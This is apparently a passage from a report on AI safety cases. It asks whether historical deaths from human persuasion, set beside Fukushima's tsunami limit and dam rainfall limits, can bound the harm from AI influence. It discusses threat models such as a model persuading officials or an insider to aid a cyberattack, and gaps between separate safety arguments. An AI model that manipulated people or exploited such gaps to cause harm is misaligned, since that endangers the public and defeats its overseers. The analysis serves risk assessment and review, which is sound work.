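A cautious developer might take the highest plausible value for each part and multiply them. RTLM shows what goes wrong. Roughly 1.5 million Rwandans could receive the station, so an AI with 1.2 billion users has an *r* of 800. Take 3.2 for *e*, from the donations experiment, and 1.7 for *n*, from monthly conversations. If *k* is 1, then

*m* = 800 × 3.2 × 1.7 × 1 ≈ 4,350,

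and the 50,000 deaths from Yanagizawa-Drott's simplest conversion become more than 200 million.

The worst mistake here is in *k*, the average number of deaths per person persuaded. RTLM's listeners lived in a country where militias were already killing people with the government's approval. Nearly all of the chatbot's users live where no massacre is under way, so *k* would be tiny by comparison. The high values also come from situations that are unlikely to occur together. The effect in the donations experiment required ten minutes of someone's full attention, but when a campaign texted a long list of voters, fewer than one in 50 replied. Wide reach tends to come with shallow contact, as it did for the unflagged stories on Facebook.

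Some factors also have limits. About 99% of the adults whom Jones reached at Jonestown died, so a persuader three times as effective could have caused almost no more deaths among them. Some factors overlap. An AI's high output of text accounts for much of its effect per conversation, so including that output in *n* as well would count it twice.

Multiplying cautious estimates can make the result far more cautious than any one of them. Suppose the four parts are independent, with bell-shaped uncertainty on a logarithmic scale, and the developer sets each at a level it has only a 5% chance of exceeding. The chance that the true product exceeds the result is then about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. The developer can't say how cautious the result is without assuming independence, and a bound of 200 million deaths would rule out every model, including harmless ones.

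It is better to calculate *m* separately for each way the harm could happen, using values that could occur together. For a model that nudges a billion users, *r* is huge, while *e* and *k* are very small. For a model that advises governments, *r* is the number of officials, and *k* can stay as high as it was in South Africa. If the same model gave the same bad medical advice to ten such governments, and each was as likely to follow it as Mbeki was to follow the dissidents, *m* would be 10. For the argument to hold, *m* must be below 0.006 if persuasion caused all 334,300 deaths in South Africa.

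## Fukushima's tsunami defences and limits taken from past records

Engineers already use limits like the one a severity bound would set. They take the worst event on record, sometimes scale it up, and build to withstand the result. The tsunami limit at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant on Japan's east coast, failed disastrously in 2011. The rainfall limit for American dams has mostly worked, but in 2024 the US National Academies recommended that agencies replace it with an estimate of probability.

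### A design height from one port

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) obtained the permit for the plant's first reactor in 1966. It set the maximum tsunami height at 3.122 metres above sea level, the level recorded at Onahama Port, 50 km to the south, after the magnitude 9.5 Chilean earthquake of 1960. That was still the licensed figure in March 2011, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015).

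The plant had some margin above the design height. The seawater pumps used for cooling stood on ground 4 metres above sea level, and the buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood at 10 metres. In the notation used for severity bounds, the safety margin *s* was about 1.3 for the pumps and 3.2 for the buildings. The tsunami of 11 March 2011 was 13.1 metres high, 4.2 times the design height, and flooded the site to 15.5 metres. The flooding cut off the power needed to cool the reactors. Three cores suffered severe damage, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

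The records used to design the defences covered only a few hundred years. They included no large earthquake on the stretch of the Japan Trench directly offshore, where one tectonic plate slides under another. Further north, past tsunamis had reached about 38 metres. TEPCO had a physical reason to discount those heights, because the northern coast has V-shaped inlets that amplify waves and Fukushima's coast is straight. But it had no physical reason to assume that the trench off Fukushima could not produce a large earthquake.

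In the 1960s, designers in other countries also started from historical maximums, but they then raised the largest recorded magnitude and assumed the earthquake would strike at the point closest to the plant. The IAEA notes that the designers of the first Fukushima units left out this step.

### Revisions and trial calculations

In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for estimating tsunami heights. TEPCO used it to run 145 simulations, which gave a maximum of 5.7 metres. However, the method prescribed which earthquakes to simulate, based on historical tsunamis, and included none in the trench off Fukushima. The highest simulated wave came from a 1938 earthquake of magnitude 7.9, which TEPCO rounded up to 8.

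In 2008 TEPCO also tested a government research body's 2002 proposal that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench. It took a model of an 1896 earthquake from more than 100 km to the north and placed it off Fukushima. The calculated wave was 9.3 metres high at the pumps for Units 1 to 4 and 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site, enough to flood the main buildings.

A further calculation used the tsunami of 869, which researchers had partly reconstructed from the sediment it left inland. According to TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*, the company received a draft paper on this tsunami in 2008. The paper's model gave a tsunami height of 8.7 to 9.2 metres at the plant.

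| Year | Basis of the figure | Height |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Chilean tsunami of 1960, as recorded at Onahama | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Standard method | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | Trial with the 1896 earthquake moved south | up to 15.7 m |
| 2008 | Trial with the tsunami of 869 | 8.7–9.2 m |
| 2009 | Standard method with newer sea-floor and tide data | 6.1 m |
| 2011 | Actual tsunami | 13.1 m, flooding to 15.5 m |

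TEPCO acted only on the results of the standard method, for instance by raising pump motors. According to the 2008 model, extending the record back to 869 would have almost tripled the design height, but that height would still have been about 4 metres too low.

### What nobody had foreseen and what TEPCO knew

Japanese scientists did not think a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima was credible. The 2011 rupture was so large that it sent out several sets of waves from different places, and some of them reached Fukushima Daiichi almost together and reinforced each other. Nobody had realised that this could happen. At Fukushima Daini, a plant 10 km away, the peaks did not coincide and the tsunami was only 9.1 metres high. The close match between the calculated height of 15.7 metres and the actual 15.5 metres at Daiichi was therefore partly luck.

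TEPCO had calculated that an earthquake below magnitude 9 could flood the main buildings, so it did not need to foresee one that large to know of the danger. The IAEA lists the company's reasons for waiting: no magnitude 8 earthquake had been recorded off Fukushima, the standard method did not include one, other official bodies did not assume one, and the tsunami of 869 needed more research. Boreholes near the plants had given mixed evidence, with tsunami deposits in two to the north and none in three to the south. These were fair reasons for further study, but they do not explain why TEPCO took no interim precautions against the higher wave, even though the regulator did not require any.

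The parliamentary inquiry, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012), called the accident "manmade" and its direct causes foreseeable. It found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. This verdict seems right at least about the flooding, because TEPCO could have protected the emergency generators from water without first working out where the next earthquake would be.

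The Onagawa plant, 120 km to the north, had an equally poor historical limit. In 1970 its owner surveyed past records and estimated a tsunami height of 2 to 3 metres. The 2011 tsunami reached 13.8 metres there, but the reactors shut down safely because the main buildings stood at 14.8 metres, about five times the historical estimate.

Stating a probability did not help TEPCO either. A trial calculation in 2006 put the frequency of a tsunami above 10 metres at Fukushima Daiichi between once in 100,000 years and once in a million. If that had been right, the chance of one within the next five years would have been at most 1 in 20,000. One struck in 2011, so the estimate was almost certainly far too low. TEPCO told the IAEA's investigators that it had not interpreted the result as a real frequency, but the Commission found that TEPCO had used a biased calculation to justify doing nothing, while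 also arguing that probabilistic methods were too uncertain to act on.

### Probable maximum precipitation

American dam engineers use a more elaborate limit called probable maximum precipitation (PMP), which is meant to be the greatest depth of rain physically possible over a given area in a given time. A 1913 flood that killed more than 600 people in Ohio, Indiana and other states led to the method's development. Engineers now use it to design and check nuclear plants, as well as dams whose failure would probably kill people. The country has more than 16,000 such dams.

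The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) describes how analysts calculate it. They start with a catalogue of extreme storms, decide which of them could have happened over the site, and move those storms there on paper. They then scale up each storm's rainfall to what it might have been in the most humid air possible. Leaving aside a correction for mountains, the calculation is roughly

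PMP = the largest value of *Pᵢ* × (*W*ₘₐₓ / *Wᵢ*),

where *Pᵢ* is the rain that fell in storm *i*, *Wᵢ* is the water vapour in the air during that storm, and *W*ₘₐₓ is the maximum water vapour for the location. As an invented example, suppose a storm dropped 500 mm of rain from air holding 50 mm of water, and the maximum is 65 mm. The scaled-up rainfall is 500 × 65/50 = 650 mm.

This is very close to multiplying *H* by *m*. The storm catalogue corresponds to the list of persuasion-driven events, and the humidity ratio to the scale multiplier.

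The rainfall limit depends most on where analysts decide a storm could have happened. In 1942 a storm near Smethport, Pennsylvania, dropped 780 mm of rain in four and a half hours, a figure measured from a mason jar because the area had no standard rain gauges. The limit for much of the eastern United States depends on how far from Smethport analysts think that storm could have occurred. The National Academies explain that several recent state studies set limits 20% to 60% below the federal ones, largely because they restricted where Smethport and a few other storms could occur.

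The catalogue is also a poor sample, because investigators surveyed storms that had killed people or destroyed railways. The National Academies think it therefore misses many extreme storms over thinly populated land. The list of persuasion disasters has the same bias towards events that did obvious harm.

### Replacing the limit with a probability

The National Academies object mainly that nobody has shown that rainfall has an upper limit. Probable maximum precipitation (PMP) is defined as a depth that rain cannot exceed, yet storms have exceeded past estimates of it. The scaling step is also weak, because neither models nor observations support the assumption that rainfall rises in proportion to water vapour. The method also does not quantify its uncertainty or account for climate change.

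The National Academies recommended redefining probable maximum precipitation (PMP) as a depth with "an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded" in a specified climate period. Existing PMP estimates already have some probability of being exceeded, although PMP is defined as an upper limit. Rough estimates of that probability range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million per year, so two dams that are both designed to withstand the PMP could differ in risk by a factor of a thousand.

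These differences matter across a whole country. If each of 16,000 dams had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of facing more rain than its limit allows, this would happen at about 1.6 dams a year. The National Academies put this at roughly two catastrophic failures a year, which they think the public would not accept. If the chance were 1 in 10 million, one of the dams would face that much rain about once in 600 years.

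Rainfall records cover at most a few hundred years, which is too short to estimate such probabilities directly. The National Academies want researchers to use climate models detailed enough to simulate individual storms. Running a model many times from slightly different starting conditions would produce far more years of weather than anyone has observed. The National Academies expect this to be possible within a decade. Until tests show that the models are good enough, agencies would keep using an improved version of the old method.

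### The case for a fixed limit

A 1994 National Academies review found many of the same flaws but saw no compelling reason for immediate widespread changes, partly because no alternative was clearly better. Federal, state and local agencies had adopted probable maximum precipitation (PMP) in the 1940s because they wanted an engineering standard for dams. With a fixed limit, a regulator can check whether a dam withstands the specified flood without first deciding what chance of a deadly failure is acceptable. The new definition requires someone to make that decision openly. The Association of State Dam Safety Officials expects the change to significantly affect dam safety programmes.

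The safety record is the best argument for PMP. According to the National Academies, dam failures from floods larger than the design are "exceedingly rare". This is good evidence that the standard protects people, but not that rainfall has a maximum. A very low chance of exceeding the limit would produce much the same record. If that chance were one in a million per year at each dam, 16,000 dams would together have only about one such flood in 75 years.

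Disasters have also raised the estimated limit on rainfall, called the probable maximum precipitation (PMP). Record rain in northern Montana in 1964 caused two dams to fail, killing 19 people, and that storm now sets the PMP for much of the Rocky Mountain region.

The record of American dams could still give a developer some encouragement, because it suggests that a cautious enough limit can be useful for decades even if the theory behind it is wrong. Probable maximum precipitation (PMP), the limit used for dams, combines extreme storms from a wide area and scales them up, whereas the original Fukushima limit was a single reading from a nearby port, with no margin added.

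### What carries over to influence

TEPCO treated a gap in the record as evidence of safety. It left out earthquakes off Fukushima because none had happened there in recorded history, though it could have looked at Chile and Alaska, where earthquakes above magnitude 9 had already happened in similar tectonic settings. A developer would make the same mistake by leaving out the persuasion of governments because no AI model has yet talked one into a lethal policy. The developer can look at South Africa, where people talked the government into such a policy.

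An AI developer would also have a conflict of interest like TEPCO's. TEPCO produced both the reassuring and the alarming tsunami estimates, and acted only on those from the approved method. The developer would choose the events, estimate the multiplier and benefit from a low result.

The physical methods used for tsunamis do not carry over to persuasion. TEPCO could model an earthquake at another point along a trench and calculate the wave because water follows known equations, but persuasion has no such equations. Sediment preserved evidence of a tsunami more than 1,100 years old, whereas most failed preachers and rejected advisers leave no evidence. Persuasion also has no measurable quantity that, like water vapour, indicates how much larger a past event could have been. The closest is the number of people within reach, which worked as a limit only at Jonestown and not in South Africa.

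The National Academies' remedy also can't be applied to persuasion yet. It depends on simulating thousands of years of storms with models that researchers can check against radar and rain gauges, and nobody has a comparably tested model of how a country responds to persuasion.

The errors are also much larger for persuasion. At Fukushima, a limit set at ten times the 1960 reading would have been 31 metres, about twice the 2011 flood level. The estimated toll in South Africa is 364 times the Jonestown toll, and the lowest estimate for the Taiping Rebellion is about 22,000 times the Jonestown toll. The EU Code requires a safety margin, but the developer's argument could not succeed with a margin large enough to cover such differences.

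Rainfall also changes slowly. According to the National Academies, two recent American dam projects, Gross Reservoir and Chimney Hollow, added 7% to their design rainfall to allow for 50 years of warming. The scale multiplier for AI could change by more than that with a single new model. It also depends on how people use the model. Someone misusing a persuasive model can look for the official who is easiest to mislead, whereas the location of a storm doesn't depend on which dam is weakest.

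## Whether a human-derived bound is defensible evidence

A developer who uses the harm from past human persuasion to bound the harm from AI influence has to defend four premises. The human toll *H* must be low enough to leave a margin below the threshold *T*. AI models must not be much more persuasive than the most harmful humans. Human persuaders and AI models must belong to the same reference class. The harm must end when the influence does.

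### Tolls already above the threshold

If *m* is 1, the model does exactly as much harm as the human persuader. With a threshold of 50 deaths, the argument then fails for Jonestown, Rwanda, South Africa and the Taiping Rebellion. Jonestown exceeds that threshold even if only about 75 people there died by free consent. With a threshold of 2,000, the argument holds only for Jonestown.

The historical record therefore counts against a claim of inability, unless the developer can show that the model is much less influential than the persuaders in that record.

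The developer could reply that *H* is the worst result of a huge number of attempts. Nearly everyone who tries to win others to a cause harms nobody, so a model as persuasive as a typical human would be harmless too. This is a good reply for a single persuader. But suppose, using invented figures, that 100 million people a year make such attempts and one of them causes a disaster every ten years. The chance per persuader is then one in a billion per year, and a model that did the work of 10 million persuaders would have a 1% chance of causing a disaster within a year. That is ten times Clymer and colleagues' 0.1% limit. A developer could add that the model doesn't try to win people to causes, but that is a claim about the model's behavior rather than its abilities.

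A critic could also dispute the thresholds. SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), covers only certain kinds of conduct, which would exclude most deaths from persuasion. For the deaths it does cover, the test is whether the risk is "foreseeable and material", and a documented history of such disasters makes it hard to call another one unforeseeable.

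The higher threshold comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company still described as the foundation of its approach when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). A model can stay below this threshold and still be unsafe. For example, a model that talked 1,500 people into their deaths would probably fall short of "severe harm". OpenAI explains that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get proportionate attention, and that its safety work also deals with many smaller harms.

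### Persuasion beyond the human range

People debate whether a model could out-persuade the best humans, an ability called "superpersuasion". It helps to separate several levels of persuasive ability. An AI might persuade as well as a good car salesman, or as well as a charismatic leader whose followers give up their old lives. It might match that leader while reaching millions of people at once with a different message for each. A still more persuasive AI might be capable of something like reliable hypnosis or, at the extreme, of producing a string of words that could make anyone do anything.

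The extreme looks very unlikely. The AI would have to predict a particular person's brain from the little that person types, and brains may be as chaotic as the weather. Greater intelligence also can't overcome every handicap. A chess program that beats every human would still lose to a mediocre player if it started with only half its pieces. The economist Bryan Caplan is confident, probably rightly, that no ten words could make him kill himself.

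Sceptics also doubt that history's famous persuaders were as powerful as they seem. Rasputin's hold over the Russian tsar and tsarina depended on their belief that he could heal their haemophiliac son, and people who resented his influence murdered him. Carl Jung saw Hitler as a mouthpiece for what Germans already wanted, which suggests someone else might have taken his place. Leaders with personality cults also had posters and broadcasts to spread their message. If these persuaders' influence came mostly from their circumstances, copying the persuader would not reproduce it.

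*H* depends on none of this, and the online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that the extreme levels don't matter much. Several twentieth-century dictators gained control of countries, so an AI that could help a human do the same would need little or no superhuman skill. The essay grants that luck played a part, but points out that it matters less to someone who can wait for years or make many attempts. It also treats the dictators' unusual ambition as evidence that they were not simply lucky. Lenin and Hitler, for example, both wrote about their plans years before they took power.

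Bayes' rule shows how far that last point goes. Suppose that one person in 10,000 has this kind of ambition, that nine in ten dictators have it, and that one person in 100 million becomes a dictator. The chance that an ambitious person becomes one is

0.9 × (1/100,000,000) / (1/10,000) = 0.00009,

or about one in 11,000. Ambition multiplies the chance by 9,000, yet almost everyone who has it still fails. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 0.9%. These numbers are invented, but they show how both sides could be right. Circumstances may defeat nearly every would-be dictator, and the risk from many attempts may still be too high for a safety case.

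The essay describes an argument with a friend who thinks that societies resist new kinds of manipulation, whereas software stays broken until someone fixes it. The resistance to South Africa's AIDS policy gives this view some support, although it took effect too late to prevent most of the deaths.

Another reason for doubt, raised by a commenter on the essay, is that evolution may have brought human persuaders closer to the limit of possible skill than human mathematicians, because persuading others has long affected reproductive success. That is plausible for persuasive skill in general, but in short text conversations AI has already beaten champion debaters, by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6 in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A developer can therefore no longer claim that models are worse than the best humans at every kind of persuasion. It would have to claim that the AI advantage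 doesn't extend to the kinds that lead to deaths, which nobody can test directly.

The argument from circumstances also weakens the developer's case more than it helps. If circumstances cause most of the harm, a mediocre persuader in the wrong place can do as much damage as a brilliant one. The AIDS dissidents, for example, did damage even though they had failed to convince most scientists.

### Which class a model belongs to

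Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* describes the general difficulty with choosing comparable events. The same event can be classified in several ways, and its probability can change with the classification. A new AI model can be classified as a persuader without an army, a mass medium, an adviser to officials or a piece of consumer software, and each description suggests a different chance of disaster.

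Philosophers usually regard the reference class problem as a problem for frequentists, who define a probability as how often something happens within a class. Hájek argues that it also affects versions of the other main theories, including the view that a probability is a degree of belief. So a developer can't avoid the problem by calling the estimate a personal judgement. Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional on some description, which removes the need for a single true value. But he concedes that this leaves open which description to act on.

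The choice matters a great deal for AI. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected classes that might serve as a starting point for estimating the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with superhuman general abilities. Depending on how he chose and combined them, the prior probability that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The table shows his figures for risk over 50 years, with averages that give less weight to examples he found less convincing.

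| Reference class | What he measured | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that died out | 0–67% | 6.69% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.61–6.33% | 3.94% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | near 0–58.5% | 2.29% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of killing 8 billion people | 0–0.104% | 0.0718% |
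| Known threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.056% | 0.00539% |

The average for intelligent species is more than 1,200 times the average for known threats. Extinction is far more extreme than 50 or 2,000 deaths, so a developer can't use these numbers. The spread between the averages matters here, and it is still much smaller than the gap between 75 deaths at Jonestown and 20 million in the Taiping Rebellion.

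Counting only AI models would not solve the problem. For past inventions, none of which has caused human extinction, Freitas-Groff uses a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After *n* cases without a catastrophe, the estimate for the next case is

0.5 / (*n* + 1).

If 100 earlier models had caused no catastrophe through influence, the estimate for the next one would be about 0.5%. Getting below 0.1% would take 500 such models, most of them weaker than the one under review. The estimate also depends on how models are counted. Grouping the same models into seven broad families would raise it to 6%.

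Critics call this kind of dispute "reference-class tennis", because each side keeps picking the classes that suit it. Freitas-Groff thinks the complaint has some force but isn't fatal. Some classes are more plausible than others, and comparing them shows which one a person has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate. He also intends the result as a starting point that other arguments can change. This is a good defence of using reference classes for forecasting, but it is less useful to a developer, who has to convince a sceptical reviewer that the risk is low and can't do that with a range that includes very high risks.

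*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that purely statistical tools can efficiently minimise the problem across a large number of predictions, though they can't solve it for an individual one. For example, an insurer with a million drivers can check whether its estimates hold up for young drivers, rural drivers and young rural drivers. But a safety case concerns one model, and there are too few comparable deployments to check its estimates in the same way.

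The developer's best option is to choose the class by how the harm happens, before calculating anything. One possible rule, which would cover the South African case, is to include every event in which people without weapons, wealth or office persuaded others to act, or not to act, and at least 50 people died as a result.

### Harm that outlasts the persuasion

The bound also assumes that the harm a model causes through people will resemble the harm human persuaders have caused. But a persuaded person may give the model access or resources it lacks, so the harm that follows may not resemble past harm from persuasion.

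A developer could reply that it may not matter whom the model persuades if other parts of the safety case show that it can't carry out a serious cyberattack or help to make a weapon, but this works only if the arguments leave no gaps between them. In the cyber template, Goemans and colleagues include a claim that the separate risks cover every major danger and remain acceptable when added up, but they leave the proof of that claim outside the template. A cyber argument might depend on the model getting no help from insiders, while the argument about influence depends on persuaded people doing only what persuaded people did in the past. Reviewers could find each argument sound even though neither covers a model that persuades an insider to help with a cyberattack.

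### How much confidence the argument can carry

Even if each premise were fairly plausible, the whole argument could be weak. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied how doubts add up, using a method called Assurance 2.0. The developer first builds a logically sound argument for safety. Critics then look for "defeaters", reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence or the inference between them. Finally, someone decides whether the remaining doubts are acceptable.

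Barrett and colleagues tried this on a small piece of the cyber template, which they expanded with invented details. The claim is that the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the AI offline within seven days. It depends on seven parts, including the evidence for each stage and the assumptions that connect that evidence to the conclusion. They gave the parts probabilities from 0.6 to 0.9. If the parts are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives about 17% confidence in the claim. A more cautious method adds up the doubt about each part and subtracts the total from 1. The result is below zero, so they round it up to zero.

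To reach 95% confidence with either method, each of the seven parts needs about 99.3%. The bound on influence has four premises, so each would need about 98.7% for the bound to reach 95%. At 90% each, confidence in the bound would be 66%. A false premise reduces that confidence to zero regardless of the others, and the premise about *H* is false when the threshold is 50 deaths and *m* is 1.

Barrett and colleagues point out that the convenient assumption of independence can mislead. It also makes a thorough argument look worse than a careless one, because each extra claim adds some doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, recommend using these totals only to compare arguments, not as absolute levels of confidence, and Barrett and colleagues agree. In an interview study they cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of such calculations and only one had a positive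 view.

Barrett and colleagues also consider making a weaker claim and having more confidence in it. Instead of saying that a model poses no unacceptable risk, a developer could offer a tail estimate. The developer still has to allow for the possibility that the estimate is wrong. Suppose that the argument puts the risk at 0.1% and deserves 95% confidence, and that the risk is 10% if the argument is mistaken. The overall risk is

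0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.6%.

Most of this comes from the chance of a mistake. Refining the tail estimate from 0.1% to 0.01% would barely change it.

The same paper contains the published argument closest to a human-derived bound. In one hypothetical step, a developer argues that no new type of cyberattack has ever caused losses above $1 billion within seven days of its detection, and concludes that an AI-enabled attack won't either. This inference depends on a side-claim that justifies using past attacks as a guide to AI-enabled ones. Barrett and colleagues present the step as an illustration and say that the surrounding argument is not strong. The cyber version has one advantage, because the seven-day limit leaves little time for losses to build up. A developer could not assume the same for influence, since bad advice to a government can do harm for years before anyone measures it.

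Someone also has to estimate the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues tested a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Their 50 "experts" were copies of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, in 40 different professional roles. On 100 forecasting questions, the panel's probabilities matched outcomes better than those from the forecasting site Metaculus. The panel then judged eight defeaters from the cyber template and gave seven of them a probability above 50%. It put the probability that developers have reasons not to shut a system down at 67%. That defeater also matters for influence, because the ability to withdraw a model is one of the better reasons for lowering *m*.

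The panel gave similar answers each time, but that is weak evidence that the answers were right, because the panel was fifty copies of one model. The copies share mistakes even when each is given a different job title.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2026 workshop with 22 experts that found similar problems across AI risk modelling. Participants worried that many current models may give only lower bounds, because each covers only some of the ways harm could happen, but setting thresholds and proving safety require upper bounds. The workshop concentrated on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but the point applies at least as well to influence.

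Jackson and colleagues also note that the number of possible correlations grows much faster than the number of quantities in a model. Five quantities form 10 pairs, and ten form 45. The bound has at least five quantities, *H* and the four parts of *m*, and some are clearly correlated. For example, wide reach tends to come with shallow contact. Most current risk models assume independence. Testing the finished model is even harder, because the catastrophes it describes have not happened.

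The human baseline may get worse with time. Jackson and colleagues expect cyberattacks made without AI to become hard to find, and the same will probably be true of propaganda, fraud and bad advice. Events from before about 2023 may be the last large set in which humans clearly did all the persuading.

Safety engineers raise a different objection. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on tests of a finished model. In aerospace, they write, a system is safe to use because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not because test planes don't crash. They warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise to confirm what the developer already wanted to do. A human-derived bound is especially open to this because *H* doesn't depend on how the model was built, so a developer could reuse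 the same argument for the next model almost unchanged.

### A ceiling and a floor

Jackson and colleagues observe that a risk model can be good enough for one purpose and inadequate for another. The same is true of the historical figures, so a reviewer should judge each use of them separately.

A reviewer should reject the figures as an upper bound. If a developer offers one anyway, the reviewer should ask for the rule that decided which events counted and for proof that the developer published it before calculating *H*. Each death toll should be given as a range, and the calculation should use the top of that range. The safety margin should be at least as large as the jumps between events in the record. South Africa's toll was 364 times Jonestown's, and with a threshold of 2,000 deaths, a margin of 364 would limit *m* × *H* to about 5.5 deaths. The claim should lapse as soon as a larger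 event comes to light, a stronger model replaces the tested one, or the model gains a new kind of user, such as government advisers. Any set of events with a meaningful death toll is unlikely to meet these requirements.

The figures work much better as a floor, meaning a level of harm that influence has already reached. One well-documented event is enough to establish a floor, so the reference class problem nearly disappears, and events missing from the record could only raise the floor. In practice, a floor prevents a developer from leaving influence out of a safety case on the grounds that words alone can't kill thousands of people.

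A cautious floor uses low numbers. The inclusion rule should admit only events with good evidence that persuasion caused some of the deaths, and the reviewer should take the bottom of each range. For South Africa, that could be the 80,500 deaths that remain if treatment would have started two years late anyway. Halving this figure as a margin still leaves about 20 times the higher threshold. If historians showed that Mbeki would have withheld the drugs without hearing from the dissidents, the claim would fail and the reviewer would need another event. The floor also comes from human persuasion, so applying it to a model requires some evidence that the model's influence is not negligible compared with that of people.

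### A prior for the tail and a check on experts

The historical record can also serve as a weak prior, an initial estimate of the tail to be revised with other evidence. Even after revision, the initial estimate can still determine the result.

With an *m* of 0.001, a threshold of 2,000 deaths and an invented rate of one event every five years, the earlier fits to four historical events give very different chances of a catastrophe in a year: 6.8% if the fit starts at Jonestown and includes the Taiping Rebellion, and 0.27% if it starts at South Africa and leaves the Taiping Rebellion out. If the model then gets a reassuring test result that is ten times as likely when no catastrophe is coming, Bayes' rule lowers these estimates to about 0.7% and 0.03%. With the same test result, the developer therefore fails the 0.1% limit using the first list of events and passes using the second.

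A reviewer should therefore ask for results under several inclusion rules, including at least one that the developer would not have chosen. Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models for a similar reason, since differences between their results show which assumptions matter most. Each result should have a range that reflects both the uncertain tolls and the small number of events. To provide a margin, the developer should use a value near the top of the combined range instead of the average. If that value is above the limit, the prior does not support the safety case, which then has to rely on tests and safeguards.

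The conditions for withdrawing the estimate should be specific too. Workshop participants generally preferred updating after important changes rather than only on fixed dates. Such changes would include a new model with a larger measured effect on people or a newly documented disaster. People outside the company should look for other such changes. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, in which the defence makes its best case and the prosecution tries to refute it.

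Historical data can also help check experts' estimates. Suppose a panel says that influence by a model would kill 50,000 people no more than once in 10,000 years. Human persuasion arguably contributed to at least three events of that size since 1800: the Taiping Rebellion, the Rwandan genocide and the South African AIDS policy. That is about one every 75 years, so the panel's estimate implies that the model is about 130 times less dangerous than all human persuaders together. This may well be right, because one model does only a small part of the world's persuading, but the panel should have to state that reasoning and defend the number.

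Freitas-Groff sees an advantage in anchoring on a historical frequency, because people are bad at judging small probabilities without one. But Barrett and colleagues list anchoring among the biases that can distort a safety case. Their concern matters more when the historical rate is used to check expert estimates, because experts who have already seen the rate will tend to give answers close to it. The reviewer should therefore collect the experts' estimates and ranges before showing them the rate, and compare the estimates only with events that meet a rule published beforehand.

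The reviewer should also decide in advance how large a gap calls for an explanation. A factor of ten seems reasonable because the tolls are so uncertain. If the experts based their estimates on the same events, the check fails because agreement would not be independent evidence. Panels of AI models probably can't provide this check, since their training data will have included accounts of Jonestown and Rwanda.
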